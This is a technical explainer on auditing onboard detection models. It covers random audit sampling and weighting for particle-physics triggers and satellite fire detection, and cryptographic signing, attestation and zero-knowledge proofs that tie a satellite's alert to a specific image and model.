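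Ackermann and colleagues used this sample to check how many good gamma-ray events the filter rejects, but it contained too few gamma rays for them to do much more than confirm that the filter keeps nearly all of them. Even the Vela pulsar, one of the brightest gamma-ray sources in the sky, contributes few. In an average 12 hours, the telescope recorded 230 events from Vela's direction during its pulses, and 176 during a quiet part of the cycle that lasts twice as long. About 88 of the 230 were therefore background, which leaves 142 gamma rays, give or take 16. Sampling one in 250 of these yields about one a day, or 800 in 700 days. If the filter wrongly rejected 1% of gamma rays, the sample would contain only about eight such errors from Vela in that time.

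One of the team's efficiency measurements, at 42 GeV, came out low. The filter accepts everything above 20 GeV, so its true efficiency there must be close to 100%, and the team attributed the low value to chance. An operator with no such rule to check the measurement against might have spent weeks looking for a fault.

Because the sample was so small, the team also checked the tests indirectly by comparing the share of events that barely passed with the share in a simulation. If a test were rejecting too many real gamma rays, the share that barely passed would probably also differ from the simulated one. From several such comparisons, they estimated that the telescope's effective collecting area was uncertain by 5–10% over most of its energy range.

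The clock-driven readouts were more useful. After launch, the team learned that leftover signals from earlier particles, which they call ghosts, made the telescope lose significantly more gamma rays than expected. The team took a representative sample of ghosts from the readouts and added it to simulated gamma rays to recalculate the losses. A further correction for how the cosmic-ray rate varies along the orbit reached 30% at low energies. The known-answer tests from before launch could not have included ghosts, since nobody had allowed for them.

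Researchers also used the one-in-250 sample to measure cosmic-ray electrons, a purpose unrelated to checking the filter. *Extending the Galactic Cosmic Ray electron + positron spectrum* (2009) describes using it as the main source of low-energy electrons, most of which a gamma-ray filter is designed to remove. Because the sampling rate was known, the team could estimate the total from the few electrons in the sample.

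### From 40 million crossings to 1,000

At CERN's Large Hadron Collider, bunches of protons cross 40 million times a second inside the CMS detector. The first stage of selection, the Level-1 trigger, has 3.8 microseconds to decide whether to keep each crossing, and it keeps 100,000 a second, according to *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025). *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* (2024) reports that ordinary processors then select about 1,000 of these a second for storage. CMS therefore stores about one crossing in 40,000.

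Most Level-1 algorithms select events with a specific feature, such as a large total energy in jets (narrow sprays of particles). Vami (2026) points out in *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* that this limits all later research, because nobody can recover a rejected event. If a new kind of particle produced an unexpected pattern, the trigger might discard every example.

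CMS therefore added two neural networks, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to detect unusual collisions of any kind. Both are based on autoencoders, which compress their input to a few numbers and try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary collisions reconstructs them well and unusual ones badly. AXOL1TL works on a list of candidate muons, jets and energy sums. To save time, it runs only the half of the network that compresses, and calculates an anomaly score from the compressed numbers. CICADA scores the energy pattern in the calorimeter before other algorithms have identified any particles. Its autoencoder is too large for the trigger, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the score. The CMS Collaboration's *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (2026) gives the computing time of AXOL1TL and CICADA as 50 to 80 billionths of a second.

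The table shows the CMS Collaboration's counts of the events each network selected in 2024 at three thresholds. An event is unique if no other Level-1 algorithm selected it.

| | Events | Unique events | Unique share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AXOL1TL, medium | 4,216 million | 738 million | 17% |
| AXOL1TL, tight | 2,617 million | 318 million | 12% |
| AXOL1TL, very tight | 948 million | 48 million | 5% |
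| CICADA, medium | 12.5 million | 2.2 million | 17% |
| CICADA, tight | 6.5 million | 0.7 million | 10% |
| CICADA, very tight | 13.5 million | 3.5 million | 26% |

CICADA's numbers are small because it collected data for only 1–2% as many collisions as AXOL1TL.

Without AXOL1TL, CMS would have lost 738 million events, but that doesn't mean they were worth keeping. A trigger that fired at random would have a much higher share of events that no other algorithm selected, since the other algorithms reject more than 99% of crossings. AXOL1TL's share of such events also falls as the threshold rises, so the events it ranks as most unusual are mostly ones CMS would have kept anyway.

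### Zero-bias data

To find out what the networks reject, CMS needs zero-bias data, meaning collisions that no algorithm selected for their content. A random trigger is the simplest way to collect them. *The ATLAS Trigger System for LHC Run 3 and Trigger performance* (2024) describes another method, used by the ATLAS detector at the same collider. When an energetic signal appears in its calorimeter, ATLAS waits for the protons to complete one turn of the ring and then records again, whatever happens. Bunches that collide more often prompt more of these recordings, so the sample represents them in proportion. The recorded collision is a new one, so its content is unrelated to the signal that prompted the recording.

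CMS trains both networks on zero-bias data, since almost all of theataset consists of ordinary collisions. It also uses these data to measure how often each network would fire. By this measure, the unique events take up less than 1% of the Level-1 rate, according to Vami. CMS also compared pairs of muons in AXOL1TL's events with those in zero-bias data. The J/ψ and the Z boson both appeared clearly in AXOL1TL's events, and the rarer Z was enriched more strongly. This is good evidence that the score measures something physical, though only for particles that physicists already knew.

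From the same comparison, the CMS Collaboration reports that both networks are biased toward collisions with many particles and a lot of energy, most of which conventional triggers already collect. *DECADE* (2025) finds that anomaly triggers in general are more likely to select fast-moving particles than slower ones. It proposes a separate score threshold for each energy range, so that slow particles are compared only with other slow ones.

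The scores also drift as the detector's response and pileup (the number of proton collisions in one crossing) change. The CMS team therefore considers continuous monitoring and periodic retraining necessary. *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC* (2026) compares fixed thresholds with ones that adapt in real time. Adapting the threshold can keep the number of selected events steady, but drift then no longer shows up in that number. It would still show up in a zero-bias sample, because changes in the sample's scores don't depend on the threshold.

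But zero-bias data can't measure recall for very rare events. ATLAS recorded about 10 zero-bias events a second in 2022, or one in four million crossings. A process that happens once a second would appear in this sample about once in 46 days of continuous running. Both collaborations therefore test their anomaly triggers on simulated signals. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that, for most simulated signals, the fifth version of AXOL1TL, introduced in 2025, detects a larger share of events than the fourth at the same total rate. It also detects more than a conventional trigger on total jet energy, while selecting fewer events. These results depend on the accuracy of the simulations, and they can't include signals that nobody has imagined.

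*Development of the CMS detector for the CERN LHC Run 3* (2023) also describes a sample taken only from accepted events. For about every hundredth event that passes Level-1, CMS stores extra calorimeter data to study bias in the trigger. These data help check how the trigger treated the events it accepted, but they can't reveal misses because the sample contains no rejected events. The paper also describes software that recalculates the trigger's results and compares them with the live ones to test whether the hardware worked as designed.

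### Weighting each check by its probability

A wildfire operator can use random samples in the same way. If the satellite sends scene i with probability πᵢ, each checked scene stands for 1/πᵢ scenes. The estimated number of missed fires is

missed fires = Σ yᵢ / πᵢ

where the sum runs over the checked scenes in which the satellite reported nothing, and yᵢ is 1 if the scene contains a fire and 0 if it doesn't. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. On average it gives the right total for any set of probabilities, as long as they are known and none is zero.

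Suppose a satellite photographs 10,000 scenes and flags 100 as fires. The operator checks all 100 and finds 60 real fires. The satellite also sends a random sample of 300 of the 9,900 unflagged scenes, so each sampled scene stands for 33. If two of them contain a fire, the operator estimates that the satellite missed 66 fires, and recall is 60 out of 126, or 48%. Without this weighting, the operator would count only 2 missed fires and put recall at 60 out of 62, or 97%.

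The weights matter just as much when checking for bias. Suppose the satellite sends one in 10 unflagged scenes from forest and one in 50 from grassland, and the operator finds six missed fires in each sample. Weighting by 10 and 50 gives an estimated 60 missed fires in forest and 300 in grassland. If the satellite correctly reported 240 forest fires and 300 grassland fires, estimated recall is 80% in forest and 50% in grassland. Because each estimate rests on only six missed fires, the 95% ranges are wide, at about 65% to 92% for forest and 31% to 73% for grassland. These ranges overlap, so the operator should check more scenes before concluding that the model is worse in grassland.

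The operator can detect changes over time by repeating the audit every season. In the first section's example, the mild season had 20 missed fires and the severe season had 330, with 300 alarms in each. A random sample of 300 of the 9,700 silent scenes would contain an average of 0.6 missed fires in the mild season and about 10 in the severe one. If the operator treats three or more missed fires as a warning, the audit would miss the severe season less than 1% of the time and raise a false warning in a mild season about 2.5% of the time. A modest random sample is therefore very good at detecting a large failure, even one that leaves the alarms unchanged.

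### No fires in 300 scenes

Small numbers of missed fires are much harder to rule out. If none of the 300 sampled unflagged scenes contains a fire, the formula for a run of correct checks gives a 95% upper limit of about 1% on the share of all unflagged scenes with a fire, or 98 out of 9,900. With 60 real fires among the 100 flagged scenes, recall could be anywhere from 38% to 100%.

The next table shows how many unflagged scenes the operator must check, without finding a fire, to be 95% sure that the number of missed fires is below a given level. The last column assumes four-band images from CogniSAT-6, at one byte per value and about 58 megabytes per scene.

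| Missed fires to rule out | Scenes to check | Data |
|---|---|---|
| 98 or more | 300 | 17 GB |
| 50 or more | 570 | 33 GB |
| 10 or more | 2,560 | 148 GB |
| Even one | 9,405 | 545 GB |

Ruling out even one missed fire requires sending 95% of the unflagged scenes, so filtering them on board would have little point. An operator with a narrow link should determine in advance how many missed fires would change a decision and size the audit accordingly.

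Sending small tiles instead of whole scenes is a good way to measure errors that are common everywhere, such as confusing snow with cloud, but not errors on rare events such as fires. Three hundred tiles of 224 by 224 pixels take up only 60 megabytes. However, a CogniSAT-6 scene contains about 290 such tiles, so 300 tiles cover about as much ground as one scene and would almost never include a fire.

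### Checking more where misses are likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of a fixed number of checks. The operator divides the scenes into groups (strata), samples each group at its own rate, and adds up the weighted results. Suppose 900 of the 9,900 unflagged scenes show land where fires are common, and the satellite missed 45 fires there and 9 everywhere else.

| | Fire-prone land | Everywhere else |
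|---|---|---|
| Unflagged scenes | 900 | 9,000 |
| Missed fires | 45 | 9 |
| Checks in a plain random sample | about 27 | about 273 |
| Checks in a stratified sample | 120 | 180 |
| Scenes each stratified check stands for | 7.5 | 50 |

Both samples have 300 checks and would on average give the correct total of 54 fires. The standard error (the typical chance error) is about 42 fires for the plain sample and 27 for the stratified one. A plain sample would need about 690 checks to be as precise as the stratified sample.

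This saving depends on the operator's guess about where the misses are. If the 180 checks outside the fire-prone land find no fires, up to 149 missed fires could still remain there. If a plain sample of 300 found none, up to 98 could remain across all the unflagged scenes. Stratifying is therefore a poor choice for someone who mainly worries about failures in unexpected places.

The operator can also set the sampling rate by the model's score. Suppose 500 unflagged scenes scored just below the threshold and 9,400 scored very low. The satellite sends a random 200 from the first group and 100 from the second, and the operator finds eight fires in the first sample and none in the second. Each scene sampled from the first group represents 2.5 scenes, so the estimate is 20 missed fires. A random sample of 300 from all 9,900 scenes would usually have included at most one of those 20.

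But finding one fire in the sample of low-scoring scenes would have added 94 to the estimate, and if a sample of 100 contains none, there could still be as many as 277 in the whole group. High-confidence mistakes are the main weakness of this method, as they are of confidence-based estimates. The low-scoring group needs a sampling rate well above zero, even if checking it seems wasteful.

ATLAS uses a similar approach to study its triggers. Giacalone reports that the collaboration trained GELATO, its anomaly trigger, on "enhanced-bias" data from 2024. These data contain a larger share of energetic collisions than a random sample would, and each event has a weight that corrects for this. ATLAS was still running GELATO's first stage at one event a second, against a target of 500, and its second stage at one event every ten seconds, against a target of 10 a second. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous,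 Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) dates GELATO's deployment to the 2026 run.

### Using the model's answers to need fewer checks

The satellite's answers for the unchecked scenes also contain information, even if they are biased. Prediction-powered inference combines them with a small random sample of checked scenes. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the formula for a mean, which in words is

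estimate = λ × (average prediction over the unchecked scenes) + average over the checked scenes of (true value − λ × prediction)

The first part uses the model's answers, and the second corrects their average error. With λ = 0, the model's answers drop out and the estimate is the average of the checked scenes. With λ = 1, the estimate is the average of the model's answers minus the average error found in the sample. For any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average even if the model is biased.

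Suppose an operator wants to know the average cloud cover over 10,000 scenes. For each scene, the satellite sends its own estimate of the cloud cover, and the operator downloads and labels 100 scenes at random. The satellite's average is 60% over the unchecked scenes and 62% over the checked ones, for which the labels give 55%. With λ = 1, the estimate is

60% + (55% − 62%) = 53%

Cloud cover varies a lot between scenes. If its standard deviation is 35 percentage points, the average of 100 labels alone has a 95% margin of error of about 7 points. If the satellite's errors have a standard deviation of only 10 points, combining its answers with those labels reduces the margin to about 2 points. The operator would need almost 1,100 labelled scenes to reach that precision without the satellite's answers.

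The satellite's answers can't fully replace the labels. In every application in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), the range calculated from predictions alone, as if they were correct, did not contain the true value. In the satellite example, the same method would have given an estimate of 60% cloud with a margin of error below one percentage point.

The method reduces the number of checks by less when events are rare. In the mild season, 2% of 10,000 scenes contained a fire, 3% led to an alarm, and 60% of the alarms were correct. If the operator checks 300 scenes at random to estimate the base rate, the best λ is about 0.6, because an alarm makes a fire about 60 percentage points more likely. The method then halves the number of checks needed. It does not help count misses if the satellite sends only labels, because the prediction for every unflagged scene is then zero and the formula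 reduces to the ordinary average of the checked scenes. Scores would help somewhat if scenes with missed fires tend to score higher than scenes without fire.

Rare events also make the margin of error unreliable. *PERRY* (2025) notes that the estimate approaches a normal distribution only as the samples grow large. If 300 checked scenes contain no fire and all have a prediction of zero, the usual calculation gives a margin of zero, although 98 fires may be missing. The operator should instead use the limit for a run of correct checks.

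### Errors in the labels and in the sampling

The weights also magnify mistakes made by the analyst who checks the scenes. Suppose the satellite has missed no fires, but the analyst mistakes 1% of fire-free scenes for fires. In 300 unflagged scenes, the analyst will report about three fires, and the estimate will be about 99 misses. A second look at those three scenes, or a call to the local fire service, would probably correct this. If the analyst instead overlooks half of the real fires, the estimate will be half what it should be. Correcting that error requires a second analyst to check all 300 scenes.

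The sampling rule can also go wrong by accident. If a satellite takes 15 pictures per orbit and sends every fifteenth, all the checks will come from the same part of the orbit. Choosing pictures at random avoids this. The software should also choose them without using the model's result, just as ATLAS records a later collision than the one that triggered the recording.

Missing files can make the model look more accurate than it is. If the satellite's memory fills up on days with many fires, the software may drop audit images on the days when the model makes the most mistakes. Suppose 20 of the 300 selected scenes never arrive and the other 280 contain no fire. If all 20 had a fire, the full sample would have given an estimate of 660 misses instead of none. The satellite should send the ID number of every selected scene, which takes only a few bytes, so that the operator at least knows what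 is missing.

The operator can also compare the scores of the sampled scenes with those of all scenes. If 5% of all unflagged scenes score just below the threshold, about 15 of 300 sampled ones should as well. Finding none would be strong evidence that the sample isn't random. A company hiding its model's mistakes could still choose easy scenes with the right mix of scores. If the satellite stores its raw images for long enough, the operator can make this harder by drawing the scene numbers on the ground after the answers have arrived. Proving that the satellite followed the rule and sent the original images, however, requires cryptography.

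## Cryptographic proof of which image and which model produced an answer

An audit sample is good evidence only if the satellite sends the images that the random rule selected, unaltered. An operator who owns the satellite can usually assume this. A flood agency that buys alerts from a company can't, because the company wants its model to look accurate, and the alerts may pass through a rented ground station and another firm's cloud storage. Two US nuclear weapons laboratories have worked on parts of this problem. Researchers at Sandia designed hardware that signs an image as it leaves the camera's sensor, and researchers at Los Alamos wrote software that proves which neural network produced an output.

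### Sandia's integrity box

*On Trusting Third-party Satellite Data* (Crosby and Brenning, 2022) describes an "integrity box", which it compares to a notary. The box sits between the camera's image sensor and the company's onboard computer and reads each raw frame directly from the sensor. It adds the time from its own clock and the orientation from its own motion sensors, then signs all of this together with the image. The computer receives the image only after it is signed and can't change a pixel without invalidating the signature.

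To trust an image, a user needs to know which device took it and whether anyone has altered it. A signature shows both. Crosby and Brenning add that the user also needs to know when and where the image was taken, which way the camera was pointing, and whether the view was real and unobstructed. The box has its own clock and motion sensors because the satellite's owner could otherwise supply false values for it to sign.

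In 2022, Crosby and Brenning demonstrated a complete prototype in the laboratory. A generator produced a light signal, the prototype signed the image, and software compared the signal in the image with a log. They planned to send a prototype to the International Space Station in early 2023, but according to Sandia Lab News' *Testing new technology and research on orbit* (2023), it was still waiting for launch that August, as one of four experiments in a payload called ASTRID. There seems to be no public report of ASTRID's launch or results. Voyager Technologies' *Voyager Wins Contract with Sandia National Laboratories* (2026) announces another Sandia payload for the station in 2027, which will test lightning and radiation sensors, but doesn't mention the prototype.

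The public evidence for the design comes from the laboratory. Crosby and Brenning report no measurements of signing time or power use, and they expect engineers to adapt the size, power and tamper protection to each satellite.

### Committing to an image in 48 bytes

Suppose a company's satellite carries such a box and photographs a river. The onboard model classifies 30% of one tile as flooded, and the agency receives this result as a 40-byte alert while the image stays on board.

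The satellite can commit to the image by sending a hash, a short number calculated from the whole file. Sandia's prototype uses a standard method called SHA-3-384, which always produces 48 bytes. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two images with the same hash. Once the agency has the hash, the company can't present another picture as the one that produced the alert.

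Anyone can hash a fake image, so the box shows where the image came from by signing the hash with a private key that never leaves the hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The prototype's RSA-4096 signatures take up 512 bytes each, while elliptic-curve signatures of similar strength would take up about 100.

Crosby and Brenning assume that the user eventually receives the image and can hash it. Alerts without an image would require a small change to the design, because the box would have to sign a short record containing the image's hash, the time, the position and the orientation. The agency could then check the signature without the image.

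They also suggest including the previous image's hash in each record, so that missing pictures leave a gap in the chain. Without the chain, the company could photograph the river three times and report only the picture with the most convincing flood. The agency also has to receive the newest hash regularly, because removing records from the end of the chain leaves no gap.

### Testing the box from the ground

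Anyone who steals the private key can sign anything. Crosby and Brenning recommend building the box in a trusted facility, loading the keys as close to launch as possible, and inspecting the hardware for tampering throughout. After launch, they rely on two tests.

In the first test, a ground station sends the satellite a random number, and the box returns it with the time and a signature. The reply has to arrive quickly, because the company could have kept the real box on the ground and had the satellite forward the number to it. If the satellite is 500 km away, the signal needs at least 3.3 milliseconds to go up and back. Forwarding it to a box 1,500 km from the satellite would add at least 10 milliseconds. The test therefore works only if the box's signing time varies by less than this added delay.

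In the second test, a tester points a light at the satellite and varies its colour or brightness in a random pattern. If the pattern appears in the signed image, the camera had a real view of the ground at that moment. The tester can order the image through an anonymous account, so the company has no reason to treat the order specially. This test requires downloading at least the part of the image that shows the light.

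Neither test protects against someone who can reconfigure the connection between the sensor and the box after launch. They could feed in fake images between tests, and the box would sign them.

### Corrections that break the signature

A signature also stops matching when somebody improves the image for a legitimate reason. Satellite companies routinely correct raw pixel values for differences in the sensor's response:

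corrected value = raw value × gain + offset

*A Step Toward Working with Untrusted Ground Stations* (Toomey and Crosby, 2022) checks such corrections by undoing them. For example, with a gain of 10 and an offset of 5, a raw value of 1 becomes 15. The user subtracts 5, divides by 10 and gets 1 again. If every pixel returns to its original value, the original signature matches, which shows that the ground station changed nothing else. The paper demonstrates this on a sample image from Planet, used in place of a raw one.

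The method needs very little computing, but it works only for reversible steps. This excludes lossy compression and the brightness stretch on CogniSAT-6, which cuts off the highest and lowest values. Classification is even less reversible, because many different images would give the answer "30% flooded". To connect that answer with the signed image, the agency needs evidence about the computation.

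### A chip that identifies the model

Attestation is the less demanding kind of evidence, in which a trusted chip reports what software the device is running. When the computer starts, the chip hashes the program and the model's weights. It then signs a record containing these hashes, the image's hash and the answer. The agency compares the model's hash with that of the version it has tested. If a command with an old directory name had loaded the wrong flood model on *Dauntless David*, this comparison would have revealed the error. On a satellite like YAM-9, the record should also include a hash of the prompt.

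Small satellites probably have enough computing power for this kind of proof. Stratosphere IPS's *Security of an In-orbit Satellite* describes four experiments on protecting a satellite's records, run on a Raspberry Pi 2, a small computer from the mid-2010s. They involve a chain of hashes and a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores keys and performs cryptographic operations. The design also uses "proof of work", which deliberately makes each new entry slow to compute. This may add little security in orbit, because an attacker on the ground could have a computer thousands of times faster than the satellite's.

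Attestation requires trusting the chip, its manufacturer and the measurement software. It also usually describes the model as it was when loaded. If radiation later flips a bit in the weights, the chip will still report the correct model, even if the damaged model now gives the same answer for every image.

### Proving the computation without showing the image

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the computer that ran the model. Let x be the image, w the weights and y the answer. The satellite proves the following statement:

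"I know an x and a w such that hash(x) = a, hash(w) = b, and the model with weights w gives y for the input x."

The agency sees a, b, y and the proof, but neither the image nor the weights. If a is the image hash that the integrity box signed and b is the hash of the agreed model, the answer y must have come from that image and that model. Corrupted weights would no longer match b, so the proof would fail.

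Checking such a proof takes much less work than repeating the computation. A neural network mostly multiplies matrices, and there is a quick way to check a product. Suppose a layer multiplies the weights W by the inputs X to give Y, and each matrix has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication in the ordinary way takes a billion individual multiplications. The checker can instead choose a list r of 1,000 random numbers and test whether

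W(Xr) = Yr

This takes only three million. If even one entry of Y is wrong, Y will almost certainly fail the test, as long as the random numbers come from a large enough range.

In a zero-knowledge proof, the satellite first commits to the values in the computation and then derives the random numbers from a hash of those commitments. It can't choose false values that happen to pass, because it doesn't know the random numbers until the values are fixed. Deriving the numbers from a hash, called the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, also means the agency doesn't have to send any questions. Other techniques hide the values and handle operations other than multiplication, such as setting negative numbers to zero.

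Los Alamos National Laboratory's *now you know* describes a program by Michael Dixon and Zachary DeStefano that proved a particular network for reading handwritten numbers had processed particular inputs. The article gives the size of such proofs as a few hundred kilobytes but does not give the time needed to produce one. It mentions satellite images only as a possible use. One of Kanyini's four-band tiles has 256 times as many values as a typical 28-by-28-pixel test image of a digit.

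The table follows the flood alert through the whole chain. It assumes Sandia's hash and signature sizes and a proof of 300 kilobytes.

| What the satellite sends | Size | What the agency can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 bytes | Someone claims that 30% of the tile is flooded |
| Image record with the box's signature | 648 bytes | The box received one particular image at the stated time and place |
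| Model's hash with the chip's signature | 560 bytes | A trusted chip reports that the named model gave this answer |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 300,000 bytes | The named model gives this answer for this image |

The first three rows would fit into five of AMARO's 300-byte messages and cost $2.50 to send. The proof would take a thousand messages and cost $500. CogniSAT-6, which has a 1-kilobyte-a-second link through other satellites, could send the proof in five minutes.

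For a single image tile, the proof is also almost as large as the tile itself. One of Kanyini's tiles takes up about 400 kilobytes, so the agency would usually do better to ask for the tile. It could then check the tile's hash, run the model on it and look at the flood. The proof saves much more data when it replaces a whole four-band scene from CogniSAT-6, which takes up 58 megabytes.

### Proving time on a small computer

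Recent methods have reduced the size of proofs. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a version of the DeepSeek language model whose outputs come with proofs of constant size, so a larger model doesn't need a larger proof. In *Scalable zkSNARKs for Matrix Computations*, Cong, Chow and colleagues (2025) aim for proofs that grow only logarithmically, a proving time that grows in proportion to the computation, and a hidden network architecture. They note that no earlier approach had achieved all three.

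Even if proving time grows only in proportion to the computation, it could be a hundred or a hundred thousand times the time needed to run the model, so the growth rate alone doesn't establish whether a proof is practical on a satellite. The engineering copy of Kanyini's camera took 5.35 seconds per tile at 6.4 W. The next table shows what different slowdowns would mean for one tile at that speed and power.

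| Proving time relative to running the model | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 9 minutes | 1 watt-hour |
| 1,000 times | 89 minutes | 10 watt-hours |
| 10,000 times | 15 hours | 95 watt-hours |
| 100,000 times | 6 days | 950 watt-hours |

At an overhead of 1,000 times, the satellite would spend about one orbit proving a single tile. Even at 100 times, proving a CogniSAT-6 scene of about 290 tiles would take 43 hours. Both are too slow for an operator who needs flood alerts within ten minutes.

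The work needed to prove an image model's output depends more on how many operations the model performs than on how many weights it has, because the model reuses the same weights at every pixel and the proof has to account for each use. A small layer with 16 input channels, 16 output channels and 3 by 3 filters has only 2,304 weights, but it performs 116 million multiplications on a 224 by 224 tile. A simple proof system that stored each product as a 32-byte number would need 3.7 gigabytes of memory for this layer alone. Methods that check whole matrices avoid most of this memory use, but memory remains a serious constraint. *TeleSparse* reduces it by setting many of the network's weights to zero, which leaves fewer operations to prove. This changes the model slightly, so the operator should measure its accuracy again.

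The choice of hash matters too, because the proof has to show that the image matches its hash. SHA-3-384 processes 104 bytes at a time, and each block involves 38,400 logical operations that take a lot of computation to prove. A 400-kilobyte tile requires about 148 million of these operations, more than the number of multiplications in the layer above. Cryptographers have designed hashes that take much less computation to prove, but the integrity box would have to use one of them from the start.

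Some proof systems also require a trusted setup, a one-time step that uses secret random numbers, which anyone who kept them could use to forge proofs. The Block's *Crypto in space* reports that Cryptosat and DoraHacks performed part of such a setup on the International Space Station. A computer in orbit can therefore take part in zero-knowledge cryptography, but contributing to a setup is a different and probably much easier task than proving an image classification. The DeepSeek system needs no trusted setup.

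Satellites may not have to produce the proofs themselves. If the company downloads the images to its own ground station, it can calculate the proofs on a large server and send them to the agency later. The agency acts on the alert at once and pays for it when the proof arrives. Because the satellite has already sent the image's hash, the company can't use the delay to prepare a better picture. This approach doesn't help if the raw images never leave the satellite.

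### Asking for an image after the answer

The same commitments allow a check that takes much less computation. The satellite sends each image's hash with the answer and stores the image. A week later, the agency requests a few images at random. If a delivered image's hash matches the one sent earlier, the image must be the original, and the agency can label it and rerun the model.

The company can't prepare for this check, because it has to commit to every image before it knows which ones the agency will want. As with known test images, thirty random requests would almost always expose a company that altered 10% of the answers. Unlike a zero-knowledge proof, this check doesn't verify the particular alert that caused an evacuation unless the agency requests that image. The agency also needs a copy of the model to rerun it.

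The hashes add little to the data budget. The box could hash each of a scene's 290 tiles separately, then combine the hashes in pairs until one is left, and the satellite would send only that final hash. If the agency later asked for one tile, the satellite would send it with nine other hashes (432 bytes in total), which are enough to show that the tile belongs to the scene. On CogniSAT-6, the satellite would then send about 200 kilobytes instead of 58 megabytes for the whole scene.

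These checks work only if the satellite still has the images. A hash can confirm that a file is the original, but it can't recreate it. If the satellite deletes its images after a day, a request a week later will produce nothing, and the agency won't be able to tell whether the deletion was routine or meant to avoid the check. Storing 200 four-band scenes a day for 30 days would take about 350 gigabytes. This is a lot for a small satellite, so the company may have to delete images earlier, and the agency would then have to request them sooner.

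The agency should agree on this period in advance and count every missing image as a wrong answer. If the company has deleted the 5% of images that show its mistakes, there is a 79% chance that at least one of 30 randomly requested images will be missing.

### Valid proofs of wrong answers

Before engineers adapted Kanyini's cloud model, it classified 457 clear tiles as cloudy. The satellite could have supplied a valid signature and a valid proof for every one of them. The proofs would have shown that the model produced these classifications from these tiles, but not whether the tiles were actually cloudy.

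The chain also doesn't detect camera faults. The integrity box would sign a blurred image as well as a sharp one. A test light on the ground can show that the camera was imaging the Earth, but perhaps not that its colours were accurate enough for the flood model. The proof also has to start from the signed frame. If the computer first cuts out a tile and stretches its brightness, and the proof covers only the model, somebody could change the picture before it reaches the model.

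In the Los Alamos article *Private and Verifiable Model Evaluation using Secure Multiparty Computation and Zero-knowledge Proofs*, Dixon (2021) overlooks this limit when discussing training. Dixon describes earlier work on verifying training across several organisations without exposing their data, and claims that in a medical version the proofs would automatically eliminate the effects of faulty patient data, even if the fault was an honest mistake. But if a nurse had typed the wrong test result, the hospital could still calculate correctly with it and prove that it had done so.

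The proofs also leave some need for trust. Dixon says that "we don't want to have to trust anyone", which is nearly achievable for the calculation but not for the image. The chain begins with a signature from a physical device, so the agency still has to trust whoever built the integrity box and loaded its keys. Crosby and Brenning therefore want an independent organisation, such as a standards laboratory, to do this work.

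How much of the chain is worth implementing depends on whom the operator distrusts. If the agency trusts the company but not the ground station, the satellite only needs to sign its alerts so that nobody can change them in transit. If the agency distrusts the company, it needs the image signed at the sensor, along with attestation or a proof. Attestation is probably the better choice on today's small satellites because it needs so little computing and data.

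A zero-knowledge proof is more useful when the company refuses to reveal its model or its pictures. The agency may have tested the model on its own images and found a recall of 90%. That figure is useful only if the company keeps using the same model, which a matching hash and a valid proof would show without exposing the weights. Los Alamos describes a similar case in which a uranium enrichment plant proves that signed sensor readings support its declared enrichment level without showing inspectors the readings.

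A proof can also be worth its cost when a large payment depends on the answer. Suppose an insurer has promised to pay $1 million if a satellite finds more than 30% of a district under water. The satellite's owner, or anyone who can alter its messages, could profit from a false alert. Transmitting a proof for $500 would cost little compared with the payment, and the insurer could use other flood records to check whether the model was right.
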